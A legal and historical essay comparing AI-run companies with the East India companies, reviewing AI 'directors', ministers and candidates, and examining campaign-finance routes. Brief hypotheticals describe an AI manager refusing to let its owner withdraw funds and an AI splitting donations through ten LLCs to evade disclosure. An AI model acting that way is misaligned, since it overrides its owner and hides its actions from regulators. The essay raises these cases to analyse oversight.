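The two accounts are compatible if the company had the legal power to govern long before it had the money and troops to use that power fully. The officials who let a small trading company hold trials in 1661 can't have expected it to take over Bengal a century later, but when it did, it already had most of the legal authority it needed.

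### Governing Batavia

After heavy fighting, the Dutch company founded Batavia in 1619 on the site of a Javanese port and ran all its Asian settlements from there. A governor-general and his council supervised trade, shipping, accounts and the army. Batavia had aldermen, an orphanage board and a drainage board, much like a Dutch town, but Gaastra writes that members of the governor-general's council usually chaired these bodies. The few free citizens had little say. Anyone with a complaint against the company had to take it to a court whose judges the company's directors had appointed.

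By 1650, according to Colley, the company had 150 ships and 15,000 men, which it used to control the supply of spices. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, where nutmeg grew, and killed, enslaved or exiled roughly 15,000 people, as Weeks recounts in *An AI for a CEO?*. It also destroyed the clove trees on several other islands so that cloves would grow only around Ambon, which it controlled. A company without soldiers would have had to outbid its competitors for the spices.

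The directors in the Netherlands had little control over what happened in Asia because letters took so long. A fleet that left Batavia in January reached home around the end of August. The directors answered urgent questions that autumn, but a committee dealt with the rest the next year, and its replies left in September. The voyage out took another seven or eight months, so officials in Batavia waited more than two years for those answers. One company official remarked that, whatever the gentlemen at home decided, "we do things here as we best understand and decide them."

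### Directors and shareholders

The Dutch charter gave directors the limited liability that Milei admires. Weeks replies that many businesses had limited liability, and that the Dutch company differed from them in having sovereign power with very little accountability. The company's finances also matter to the comparison, because its managers learned to keep the owners' money.

The charter entitled shareholders to withdraw their capital after ten years and to receive a payment once 5% of the proceeds from a return cargo had come in. The directors ignored both terms, and the States General, the Dutch parliament, supported them. The original capital stayed in the company for as long as the company existed. Gaastra explains that the directors wanted growth and continuity, while the shareholders wanted a quick return. Marta would be in the same position if her AI manager refused to let her empty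 the shop's account, except that the Dutch directors were human and had parliament's support.

The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2021) traces a similar change in England to 1657, when the company's board took on a duty to protect its permanent capital instead of following the shareholders' instructions. It concludes that letting an AI control a company is less radical than it sounds. That is true of the separation between owners and managers, but an AI manager has no savings to lose, whereas a Dutch director had to invest at least 3,000 or 6,000 guilders of his own money in the company, depending on the city, and was liable for his own fraud.

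In principle, shareholders could question and replace human directors. Shareholders of the English East India Company certainly questioned theirs. According to Philips's *The East India Company 1784-1834* (1940), two or three hundred of them usually attended the company's meetings, and their debates were sometimes better than those in the House of Commons. Replacing a director was much harder. Each of the 24 directors served for four years, left for one, and was then normally re-elected, because the directors in office circulated a list of recommended candidates. Philips counts only three attempts to defeat the list between 1784 and 1834, all unsuccessful, and concludes that directors in effect held office for life. One director objected in 1829 when his colleagues told him to resign because he had lost his sight and hearing.

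Limits on voting power didn't work very well either. No shareholder could have more than four votes, however much stock he held, but someone with £10,000 of stock could get ten votes by splitting it among several holders. Any limit that applied separately to each AI-run company would have the same weakness, since one AI could set up ten of them.

### What a monopoly cost in London

In the early 1690s, the English company needed its monopoly renewed but had forfeited its charter by failing to pay a new tax. *The Government of India*, a legal history, reports that "profuse" bribes by the company's leader, Sir Josiah Child, helped win the charter back in 1693. The Crown gave another reason in the new charter, which Linguistic DNA reproduces. It said that enforcing the forfeiture would cause disorder for the company and for everyone whose trade depended on it, especially in remote parts of the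 world.

The English state had the legal right to end this company over an unpaid tax bill, but decided that doing so would be too disruptive. That precedent counts against Milei's assurance that a state can always dissolve an AI-run company.

In January 1694 the Commons resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade with the East Indies unless an Act of Parliament prohibited it. The East India Company told its agents in Asia to ignore the resolution. In 1698 it offered the government a loan of £700,000 in return for a monopoly secured by law, but a rival group offered £2 million and won the right to form a new company. The old company responded by buying £315,000 of the stock that funded its rival. It also had the ships and trading posts. The two companies agreed to combine in 1702.

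After that, the united company paid for its privileges mainly with loans to the state.

| Act of | What the company gave the state | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| 1707 | A loan of £1.2 million without interest | Monopoly until 1726 |
| 1730 | £200,000 without interest, and a cut in the interest on earlier loans from 5% to 4% | A further term |
| 1744 | A loan of more than £1 million at 3% | Monopoly until 1780 |

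Ministers found these bargains hard to resist. Before the 1707 Act, the government paid 8% interest on a debt of £2 million, or £160,000 a year. Afterwards it paid the same amount on £3.2 million. The cost of the extra £1.2 million fell on merchants who couldn't compete and customers who paid monopoly prices, so it didn't appear in the government's accounts.

The Dutch company's renewals worked similarly. In 1647 it paid the States General 1.5 million guilders for another term, according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. Gaastra adds that Dutch cities demanded seats among the directors in return for their support, and that Haarlem and Leiden got them. The charter's expiry dates gave legislators regular opportunities to collect payment, when they should have been opportunities to reconsider the charter. This is a reason to be careful about relying on the 36-month limit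 in Delaware's draft.

### Bengal and the first rescue

The English company's army began in 1748 with a small force of Indian soldiers at Madras, raised during a war with France. In June 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of its troops to victory over the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. He had secretly agreed with one of the ruler's commanders to put the commander on the throne. The company now decided who governed Bengal, one of the richest regions in India.

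Chandra recounts that in January 1759 Clive himself wrote to William Pitt the Elder, the minister running the war, that the Crown should take over because the company could not manage so large a territory. The Crown did so in 1858.

In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected about £1.65 million a year to remain after expenses. Until then the company had needed to sell goods before it could pay its soldiers. Now it could pay them from taxes, and they protected the tax collectors.

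The British government wanted a share, and in 1767 the company agreed to pay it £400,000 a year. Politicians speculated in the company's stock while Parliament debated what to do about Bengal. But the surplus was much smaller than Clive had expected. War and administration were expensive, a terrible famine struck Bengal in 1770, and the company kept paying large dividends. By 1772 it couldn't meet its debts.

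Parliament rescued the East India Company in 1773 with a loan of £1.4 million, and limited its dividends until it repaid the loan. The Regulating Act of the same year created a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a court in Calcutta, and gave ministers access to the company's letters from India. According to a review in the history journal Connections, Phillips and Sharman's book explains that the company was largely free of Parliament as long as private investors paid for its operations, but the cost of its wars made it dependent on public money, which led to oversight.

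### Eighty-five years from regulation to Crown rule

The rescue did not settle who was in charge. In 1783 Charles James Fox introduced a bill to put the company under commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned hard against it. King George III, who wanted to be rid of Fox, had the House of Lords reject the bill and then dismissed the ministry. Meanwhile, Parliament passed an Act, reproduced by The Statutes Project, that gave the company more time to pay £644,743 in customs duties and still let it pay a dividend.

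William Pitt the Younger's India Act of 1784 left the company in place but created a Board of Control of six ministers and advisers. According to the summary in *1784 India Act*, the Board could see all the company's papers and give its directors orders they had to obey in practice. Shareholders lost the power to overturn a decision that the directors and the Board had both approved.

Pitt kept all 24 directors because he thought a large group would be harder for politicians to influence. The company controlled thousands of well-paid jobs in India, and it kept its power partly because many people who disliked it were even more afraid of what a prime minister might do with those jobs.

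His arrangement didn't prevent political influence for long. Henry Dundas, who presided over the Board, used the government's influence among shareholders to get his allies elected as directors. East India interests also had influence in Parliament, and Philips listed the members who held such interests between 1780 and 1834. The Board itself was small, and the *East India Company Act 1793* capped its yearly expenses, apart from its members' salaries, at £11,000.

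By 1815 the company had an army of about a quarter of a million men. But it was losing its position as a trader, because other merchants wanted access to Asia and free trade had become popular. In 1813 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except for tea, and in 1833 it ended the remaining monopoly, on trade with China. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

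The company itself survived until 1874 because the 1833 Act had promised its shareholders dividends of 10.5% a year for forty years. Indian taxes funded the dividends, though Indians had never had a vote in the company or in the Parliament that closed it. When the forty years ended, shareholders received £200 for every £100 of stock, or £12 million in all.

The Dutch company lost its independence more quickly. A war with England from 1780 stopped its ships from coming home, and it survived only because the state guaranteed its debts. A new government replaced its directors in 1796, and its charter ended in 1800. Its territories then became Dutch colonies, and Indonesians did not win independence until the late 1940s. In both empires, the people the company had ruled gained self-government long after the state regained control of the company.

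### What could happen without a charter

Milei is right that an AI-run company would have no army or territory, which is the largest difference between the two cases. The Dutch company could seize an island whose inhabitants sold nutmeg to someone else, but an AI-run company that hired gunmen to do this would be committing a crime. Phillips and Sharman also argue that states have become much stronger and no longer let private companies share the right to make war.

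Colley is less sure that the age of company-states is over. She suggests that a company such as the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei doesn't need its own warships if its technology can control or disable other people's. This is speculation, and she offers no case of such a company governing a population. But a government could also make itself dependent on AI-run companies by hiring them to assess taxes or run its communications. The English company's early history suggests that each of these contracts deserves attention even while the contractor is small, because powers that seem minor can matter a great deal once it has money.

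Dutch directors could understand the letters they received from Batavia, but the letters came too late, because an answer could take two years. A regulator today could read an AI's records within seconds, if the law required the company to keep them, but would struggle with the number of decisions. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and an inspector can check 50, the inspector sees one in 200, and may not understand the reasons for those.

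Financial dependence could recur with the least change, since it needs neither soldiers nor a charter. A government that relied on a few AI-run companies for taxes or loans would have the same reason to extend their privileges as Queen Anne's ministers had in 1707. The danger would be greater if automation had already reduced tax revenue from workers. Ordinary competition for investment, such as Milei's offer of low taxes to AI companies, is a weaker form of this dependence.

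Legislators can also still own shares in the companies they regulate. An AI-run company with human shareholders could therefore gain support in a parliament simply by doing well. An ownerless company would have no shares, so it would have to win support through donations, jobs or contracts.

The East India companies' shareholders rarely removed a director, so replacing human directors with an AI would weaken shareholders' control less than it would weaken the control of the courts and Parliament. An Act of 1754 allowed English courts to punish the English company's senior officials for oppression in India, and Parliament later spent seven years trying Warren Hastings, the company's first governor-general of Bengal, before acquitting him. Even an unsuccessful prosecution may frighten other officials, but prosecutors would have no comparable way to deter an AI.

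The British and Dutch governments gained the most control over their chartered companies when the companies ran out of money, in 1773 and 1784 in Britain and after 1780 in the Netherlands. A struggling AI-run company might give a government the same opportunity. A profitable one might never need a rescue, so legislators who waited for a crisis before setting conditions might never get the chance.

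## AI systems as directors, ministers and candidates

The East India companies' directors were people whom a court or Parliament could question individually. Most company law still requires at least one human director, and countries generally expect their ministers and legislators to be human too. Since 2014, several organisations have nevertheless announced that an AI system had taken such a post. Most of these systems turned out to be advisers. If a system had real power, or might have gained it, that power depended on a human who had promised to follow its decisions.

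### Who may sit on a board

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", which rules out both AI systems and other companies. In Britain, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be human, and the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but ten years later ministers had still not brought the ban into force. An AI-run company could therefore sit on a British board alongside a human director, though the AI system itself could not.

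In Kazakhstan, a civil-law country, Article 54 of the law *On joint stock companies* allows only an individual to be a director and forbids directors to transfer their functions to other persons.

LLCs do not need a board. The form borrows from partnerships, whose owners agree among themselves who runs the business. Delaware lets an LLC's owners remove a manager's duties of loyalty and care, leaving only a basic duty of good faith. A corporation's shareholders may never meet its directors, so they rely on duties they did not negotiate, and courts can enforce those duties only against somebody they can fine or ban from office.

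### Four systems in the boardroom

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. VITAL assessed life-science companies, and Fergana News writes that it could vote on investments alongside the human directors. It can't have had a legal vote, because Hong Kong recognises only humans and some companies as directors. The firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later described VITAL as an observer, but he also said the directors had agreed not to make an investment unless VITAL supported it. That agreement would have given VITAL something close to a veto, but only as long as the directors kept to it.

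In August 2022, the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named Tang Yu, a virtual character, the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. A chief executive can't vote on the board without also being a director, and NetDragon didn't claim that Tang Yu was one. Chinese law bars anyone without full legal capacity from senior management, so the title probably had no legal effect. NetDragon said Tang Yu would speed up routine processes and supply data for decisions. Software can do that without a title, which suggests the appointment was mainly publicity.

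In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board seat for Aiden Insight, an AI observer that the local technology company G42 had developed. The lawyer Ospanov (2025) explains in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Aiden follows the board's discussion as it happens, picks out themes and makes recommendations. It has no vote, so rules that require directors to be natural persons do not prevent it from holding the seat.

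Samruk-Kazyna, the state fund that manages Kazakhstan's national companies, is the only one of the four organisations whose claim to have given an AI a legal vote needs serious examination. The government is its sole shareholder, and elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board on 26 September 2025. A week later, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI as a digital independent director with voting rights. The system analyses the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents. Its vote covers strategy, finance and governance, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

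That vote is probably invalid. Ospanov's argument suggests that the appointment was unlawful, though he doesn't say so. The special law governing the fund determines who elects its directors but not who is eligible. General company law therefore applies, and under Article 54 a director must be an individual. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited the rule that its shareholder elects the board. If that were enough, the government could also appoint a company as a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law doesn't allow either.

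Ospanov also asks who would sign SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing without meeting. A human who signed for it might be performing a function that a director may not transfer. Somebody has presumably already completed a ballot for SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings after its election, and that the board met in person only five times in all of 2025, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been a written vote.

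A legal challenge is unlikely. Kazakh law lets a shareholder contest an unlawful board decision, but the only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. A director who was absent or voted against the decision could also sue if the board had broken the rules of procedure. The fund's investors and business partners bear the remaining risk, so Ospanov advises them to obtain written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in.

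SKAI's vote may not matter much, because on a board of eight it can change the result only if the other seven directors split four to three. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would write SKAI's instructions and that outsiders would never learn what they were.

The fund's descriptions of SKAI differ. It told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of a later sustainability report, lists SKAI as an ordinary member and counts only four directors, all human, as independent. The annual report describes AI as a way to analyse data and prepare recommendations for the board. SKAI therefore looks like an adviser that has a board seat but whose vote is doubtful. IT specialists told Fergana News it was a publicity stunt, and the fund did unveil it to the president at a technology forum.

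### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's president signed two decrees that made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence. The minister, Diella, is a software platform that processes data on public contracts and is meant to prevent corruption.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those parts of the decrees. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), the judges did not examine the merits. They held that the decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule for the court to review. They also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because the decrees had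 taken no power from them.

The court found that Diella has no legal personality, can't act independently and never became a member of the Council of Ministers. It also said, in passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), that the rules on eligibility for office do not apply to a program. Because Diella is not legally a minister, it doesn't have to meet the requirements for ministers.

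Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, arguing that a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions, and that presenting a program as a minister was more than a matter of image.

The ruling also affects officials who use other AI systems. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court said that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power. The official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible and can't use the technology as an excuse. The court also wanted human oversight and a way to suspend a system if somebody might have tampered with its data.

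Diella's appointment remains in force, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026). Officials could still approve every recommendation it makes, but a company that lost a contract might then argue that no official had really made the decision, and the court's remarks would support that argument.

### Candidates with a human on the ballot

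Politicians who campaign on behalf of an AI have been more open about who would decide. None of them has won a seat.

| AI system | Human candidate | Election | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Steve | Steve Endacott | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 |
| VIC | Victor Miller | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | 327 |
| Gaitana IA | Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón | Colombian Congress, March 2026 | under 3,000 |

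Endacott, a businessman, ran a company that builds voice chatbots. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* describes his plan for AI Steve to talk with voters, summarise what they wanted and turn the summaries into policy. AI Steve could reportedly hold 10,000 conversations at once. Endacott would attend Parliament and vote as AI Steve decided, even when he disagreed.

Miller, a library employee, built VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) on OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran for mayor as its human proxy. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified elector, meaning a human, could run for office. Miller stayed on the ballot because he was a qualified elector himself. OpenAI then disabled the chatbot for breaking the company's rules against political campaigning. If OpenAI had done this after Miller won, he would have had to find another model or make the mayor's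 decisions himself.

Members of Colombia's Indigenous Senú community developed Gaitana IA to reach agreement online. Natalia Aase, one of its founders, told Acosta (*‘Gaitana IA’*, 2026) that humans led the project and that the software organised people's proposals instead of generating its own. The legal candidates were Redondo, an engineer who ran for the Senate, and Rincón, a sociologist who ran for the House of Representatives. Gaitana won less than 2% of the votes for the Indigenous seat.

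If Congress had to vote on a 200-page bill, Gaitana would turn the bill into a few simple pictures with the key facts, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race*. Users would answer yes or no, and the majority would decide its vote. This is closer to a running referendum than to government by AI. Aase thinks it would resist corruption, because at least 100 people have to approve a decision and nobody can bribe 100 strangers. But someone could influence the result without bribing anyone, by controlling how the software summarised the bill.

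Political parties can use the same arrangement. In September 2025 a small Japanese party, Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI would lead it, with a doctoral student, Koki Okumura, as its nominal leader.

### Can a director promise to obey?

Rules that require an office-holder to be a natural person don't stop that person from following an AI's judgement. Some American states' bans on AI legal personhood also bar AI systems from serving as company officers, but a human officer who obeys an AI complies with those bans too. Any limit on obeying an AI has to come from the duties of the office.

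Under section 173 of the Companies Act, British directors must exercise independent judgement. Suppose Marta is a director of a British company that sells her bicycle lights, and has promised her fellow shareholders to approve whatever the company's AI recommends. The AI recommends cheap, untested batteries, and she approves them in ten seconds. She has probably breached both section 173 and her separate duty to take reasonable care. She could lawfully have followed the same advice if she had considered it properly and agreed with it.

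The duty has gaps, however. Section 173 permits anything that the company's constitution authorises, so the founders could use the constitution to require directors to follow the AI. Marta would still owe the duty of care, but directors owe their duties to the company, not to its customers. If she held all the shares, she could excuse her own breach as long as the company was solvent. She would be at greater risk if the company had other shareholders, or if it failed and a liquidator examined its records.

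Delaware's courts let directors rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, but the directors must still make the decision themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute presentation. A director who had promised in advance to agree would have an even weaker defence. Delaware later allowed corporations to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowingly ignoring their responsibilities.

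Kazakhstan's rule looks the strictest, since it bans directors from transferring their functions to other persons at all. Read literally, it doesn't cover transfers to an AI system, which isn't a person. A court would probably read the rule more broadly, because otherwise a director could give a program powers that she couldn't give her deputy.

In Britain, a person outside the board whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow is also covered, as a "shadow director", and can owe a director's duties. An AI system can't be a shadow director, again because it isn't a person. The firm that writes the system's instructions might be one, unless a court saw the firm as only a professional adviser.

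### Can a legislator?

Legislators have much more freedom. Under Germany's constitution, members of parliament are not bound by orders or instructions and answer only to their conscience. France's constitution voids any binding mandate. In 1947 the House of Commons resolved that its members should not limit their independence through contracts with outside bodies.

A legislator can still keep a promise that these rules make unenforceable. Endacott could have spent a whole parliament voting as AI Steve decided, and no British court could have reviewed those votes, because courts may not question proceedings in Parliament. American legislators have similar protection, and many sign pledges, such as a promise never to raise taxes. Taking money to vote as a company's AI directs would be the crime of bribery, but only because of the payment.

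Ministers and mayors have less freedom than legislators, because courts can review many of their decisions. If Miller had become mayor and refused someone a permit only because VIC advised it, the applicant could probably have asked a judge to decide whether Miller had considered the case at all.

### Whether to allow the promise

Voters already elect people who promise to follow a party, a union or a local ballot. Banning candidates from promising to follow an AI system would overrule voters who prefer its judgement to a politician's. The ban would also be nearly impossible to enforce, because a legislator can consult a chatbot in private before every vote. It would mostly make the practice harder to see. And as long as a human holds the seat, she can break the promise if the system recommends something terrible.

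On the other hand, voters can't easily tell what they are choosing. A party has a programme, a record and members who complain when it changes course. A model's supplier can replace it overnight or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with VIC, and the model's instructions may be secret, as Polovinko expects SKAI's to be. The promise also gives the legislator an excuse. She can say that voters chose the system and that she only did what she had promised, and the system holds no seat that voters could take away.

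The danger grows with the number of legislators who follow the same AI. If a parliament of 100 has two opposing blocs of 45 and the other ten members all follow one AI, that AI decides every vote on which the blocs disagree. Whoever writes its instructions has more influence than any party leader, without having stood for election. Ten independent members could also decide those votes, but a lobbyist would have to persuade at least six of them separately.

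Most of these objections are to secrecy and concentration. Disclosure would deal with much of the secrecy. The law could require a legislator who promised to follow an AI to disclose the model, its version and its instructions, along with each recommendation and her vote. Voters could then see how often she had disagreed with it. Disclosure would do less about concentration, such as ten members openly following the same model, although voters would at least know about it before the next election.

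The case for forbidding the promise is stronger for directors than for candidates. Voters can remove Endacott if they regret electing him, but the cyclists whose garages burned never chose Marta and can't vote her out. Shareholders can accept the risk of a director who doesn't think for herself, but not on behalf of the people the company might harm.

In a legislature, the rule most worth keeping is that nobody can enforce a member's promise to vote as an AI system advises. If AI Steve's supplier could sue Endacott for voting against the system's advice, he would have a strong reason not to use his own judgement when it mattered most.

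## Political spending and lobbying by AI-controlled companies

An AI-run company can influence the law by spending money on elections and lobbying. Suppose Marta's bicycle-light shop has grown into a business with $1 million to spare. Congress is considering a battery-safety bill that would cost the company much more than that, and the AI running the company recommends spending the $1 million to defeat the bill.

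### Five ways to spend $1 million

A corporation can't give the money to federal candidates who oppose the bill, because federal law has barred such contributions since 1907. Whether an LLC can give depends on how it is taxed. The Federal Election Commission's *Can my campaign accept partnership/LLC contributions?* (2023) explains that an LLC taxed as a corporation can't give to federal candidates either. If Marta is the LLC's only member and hasn't chosen corporate taxation, the law treats the gift as hers. In the 2026 elections, she could give each candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election.

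The law does not limit independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. So the company could spend the whole $1 million on adverts against the bill's sponsor. But if the AI emailed the sponsor's opponent to ask which adverts would help most, the spending could become an illegal contribution.

The company could also give the money to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures, or to a non-profit that doesn't publish its donors' names. Or it could hire lobbyists to talk to members of Congress about the bill.

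| Route | How much the company can spend | Who registers, signs or reports |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a federal candidate | Nothing if taxed as a corporation; otherwise $7,000 per candidate, counted as Marta's | The LLC tells the campaign whose money it is, and the campaign's treasurer reports it |
| Independent expenditure | $1 million | The company reports large sums to the FEC within 48 hours, or 24 hours near the election, and somebody certifies under penalty of perjury that it did not coordinate |
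| Super PAC | $1 million | The super PAC registers with the FEC, and its treasurer signs reports naming anyone who gave over $200 |
| Non-profit | $1 million, but campaigning can't be the non-profit's main activity | An officer signs a yearly tax return, which usually keeps donors' names private |
| Lobbying | $1 million | The lobbying firm registers with Congress, names its client and reports every quarter |

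Most of these routes require a human signature, but the signature doesn't show that a human made the decision. A super PAC's treasurer confirms that the figures are right, but not that a person chose which candidates to support. Marta could sign the company's own reports without having read the adverts.

California more usefully requires an LLC that gives money in state politics to name a "responsible officer", the individual with primary responsibility for approving its political activities. According to the *LLC fact sheet* from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, that officer may be liable even for violations that they negligently caused someone else to commit. If Marta were the responsible officer and let the AI choose the donations, she would have a reason to check them. A company that no human controls could not truthfully name a responsible officer.

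### Following the money to an owner

Federal rules are meant to trace an LLC's donation to the people behind it. According to the compliance firm State and Federal Communications, these rules depend on who owns the LLC, if it isn't taxed as a corporation. If its only member is a human, a super PAC must report that member as the donor, not the LLC. Otherwise, the super PAC must report both the LLC and its partners.

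For years the FEC's six commissioners split 3–3 on whether to enforce these rules for super PACs. That changed after a case in which two LLCs each gave $100,000 to a super PAC that reported only the LLCs' names. *Donors and Super PACs Beware*, by the law firm Nossaman, describes the decision as notice that the FEC would now enforce the rules.

Marta could still keep her name out of the super PAC's report by choosing to have the LLC taxed as a corporation, because the super PAC would then name only the LLC. If the LLC had no members, the super PAC would have nobody else to name under the rules. With LoPucki's pair of LLCs that own each other, the super PAC could report each company as the other's owner without naming a human.

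A non-profit can hide the source of the money more simply. If the company gives it $1 million and it passes half to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the non-profit as the donor. The non-profit can also run "issue ads", which criticise a politician's record without telling anyone how to vote. Federal law requires some reporting of broadcast issue ads close to an election, but many others don't have to be disclosed.

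Michigan's voters tried to close this gap in November 2026, when 81% of them supported Proposal 2. It would require groups to register and disclose their finances if their issue ads mention candidates in any way. On 2 December, federal judge Paul Maloney blocked that provision for at least four weeks because he thought it covered too much ordinary discussion of issues, according to Michigan Public's *Federal judge suspends part of Michigan ‘money out of politics’ law* (2026). The order is temporary, but it shows that courts can block even disclosure rules on constitutional grounds.

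The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 may not cover lobbying by an AI. It defines a lobbyist as an "individual" whom a client pays to contact officials, and a company that does its own lobbying has to register only if it employs such a person and spends enough on lobbying. An AI isn't an individual, so a company with no employees could apparently have its AI lobby every member of Congress without registering. Human lobbyists are probably more effective for now, because they know the legislators and their staff. Congress could easily require AI-run companies to register by basing the duty on contacts with officials, whether a person or an AI makes them.

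### Giving in another's name

The federal rule against straw donors bars anyone from making a contribution in another person's name or knowingly letting someone else use their name for one. It applies to contributions to super PACs as well as to candidates, and it treats companies as persons.

Suppose Marta's AI sets up ten LLCs, moves $100,000 from the company to each, and has each one give the money to the same super PAC. The rule covers this because the company is the real donor and is giving in the LLCs' names. The company can break the rule, as can any human who knowingly helps, but the AI can't because it isn't a person. A criminal conviction requires a knowing and wilful violation, which would be hard to prove against Marta if the AI never told her about the plan.

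The ban on making political donations in someone else's name probably doesn't cover ten AI-run shops that each earn $100,000 and give it to the same super PAC on the advice of one AI. Each shop would be giving its own money in its own name. Voters would see ten donors, even though one AI had made all ten decisions.

Congress has addressed a similar problem by making political committees controlled by the same company or union share a single limit on what they can give to a candidate. A shared limit wouldn't work for super PACs, which can accept unlimited amounts, but a disclosure rule could require companies to disclose when the same AI system, with the same instructions, directs their political spending. Enforcing that rule would depend on records like the log that Delaware's draft requires.

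### The AI industry's super PACs

AI companies and their investors already use most of these routes. Because humans direct this spending, the figures show how much a business interest can spend and what it gets in return, but not what an AI would choose to do.

The largest network, Leading the Future, supports lighter and more uniform regulation of AI. It has $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million and that two veteran political operatives run the network. Its non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors.

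On the other side, Public First Action, which favours more government oversight, has raised $80 million. Half of it came from Anthropic itself rather than from its founders or investors.

These sums are large for a single industry but a small part of American election spending. Outside groups reported $4.21 billion in independent expenditures in 2024, according to KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics*. Leading the Future's $125 million equals about 3% of that.

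| To 20 October 2026 | Primaries | General election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | about $26 million | about $8 million |
| Groups favouring stronger safeguards | $32.1 million | $6.9 million |

The figures in the table come from CNBC's analysis of FEC filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. They add up to $73 million, but the report gives a total of $78.5 million without explaining the difference.

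The results suggest that money alone doesn't decide elections. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future's network spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who had written state rules on AI safety. Bores lost 39% to 35%, even though a committee that Anthropic backs spent about $15 million to support him. In November, most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which relies on reporting by *WIRED*.

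The spending may deter legislation even when it fails to win elections. Legislators who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to introduce AI bills, and nobody can count the bills that are never introduced. The adverts don't have to mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to talk about the economy and immigration instead. Marta's company could run adverts attacking the battery bill's sponsor over crime, and voters would have no reason to connect them with bicycle lights unless they looked up who had paid.

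### Why American companies can spend on elections

In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred companies from spending on ballot questions that didn't materially affect their business. Banks and other companies wanted to campaign against a state income tax proposal. The majority reasoned that the value of speech to the public doesn't depend on whether it comes from a company or a human.

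Twelve years later, in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*, the Court allowed Michigan to ban companies' independent expenditures in elections for state office. It reasoned that the law helps companies build up wealth, and that this wealth has little to do with how much the public supports their political ideas.

In 2010, *Citizens United v. FEC* overruled *Austin* by five votes to four and allowed companies to make unlimited independent expenditures. The Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place, and eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. A lower court then relied on *Citizens United* when it allowed unlimited gifts to the committees that became super PACs.

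*Austin*'s reasoning fits an ownerless AI-run company better than it fit the Michigan Chamber of Commerce, whose members had chosen to join. People who buy a company's bicycle lights aren't endorsing its politics, and an ownerless company has no shareholders who could object. But *Citizens United* rejected this reasoning for companies in general, partly because it could also justify silencing newspapers, which are often companies. The question now is how far the Court's reasons for protecting companies' speech apply when an AI is in charge.

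One reason for protecting companies' political speech is that a company is a group of people, who don't lose their right to speak by joining together. This protects Marta's company fairly well, because she owns it and could stop the adverts. Her lawyers would add that many human owners approve campaigns they haven't read, and that courts don't test how carefully those owners thought about them.

If a company has no members, it's hard to say whose right a ban on its political spending would violate. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) describe companies as real, but made up of legal relations between existing people. They argue that even when the law makes a river a person, the legal person is an organisation connected to a group of humans. An AI-controlled company without members has creditors and customers, but they didn't join together to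 express a view.

Lacking members can't be enough to cost a company its speech protection, because many American non-profits have no legal members and courts still protect their speech. Those non-profits do have human directors who decide what to say. The better argument for restricting a memberless company is therefore that no human controls it, and that argument would fail if the company had a human manager.

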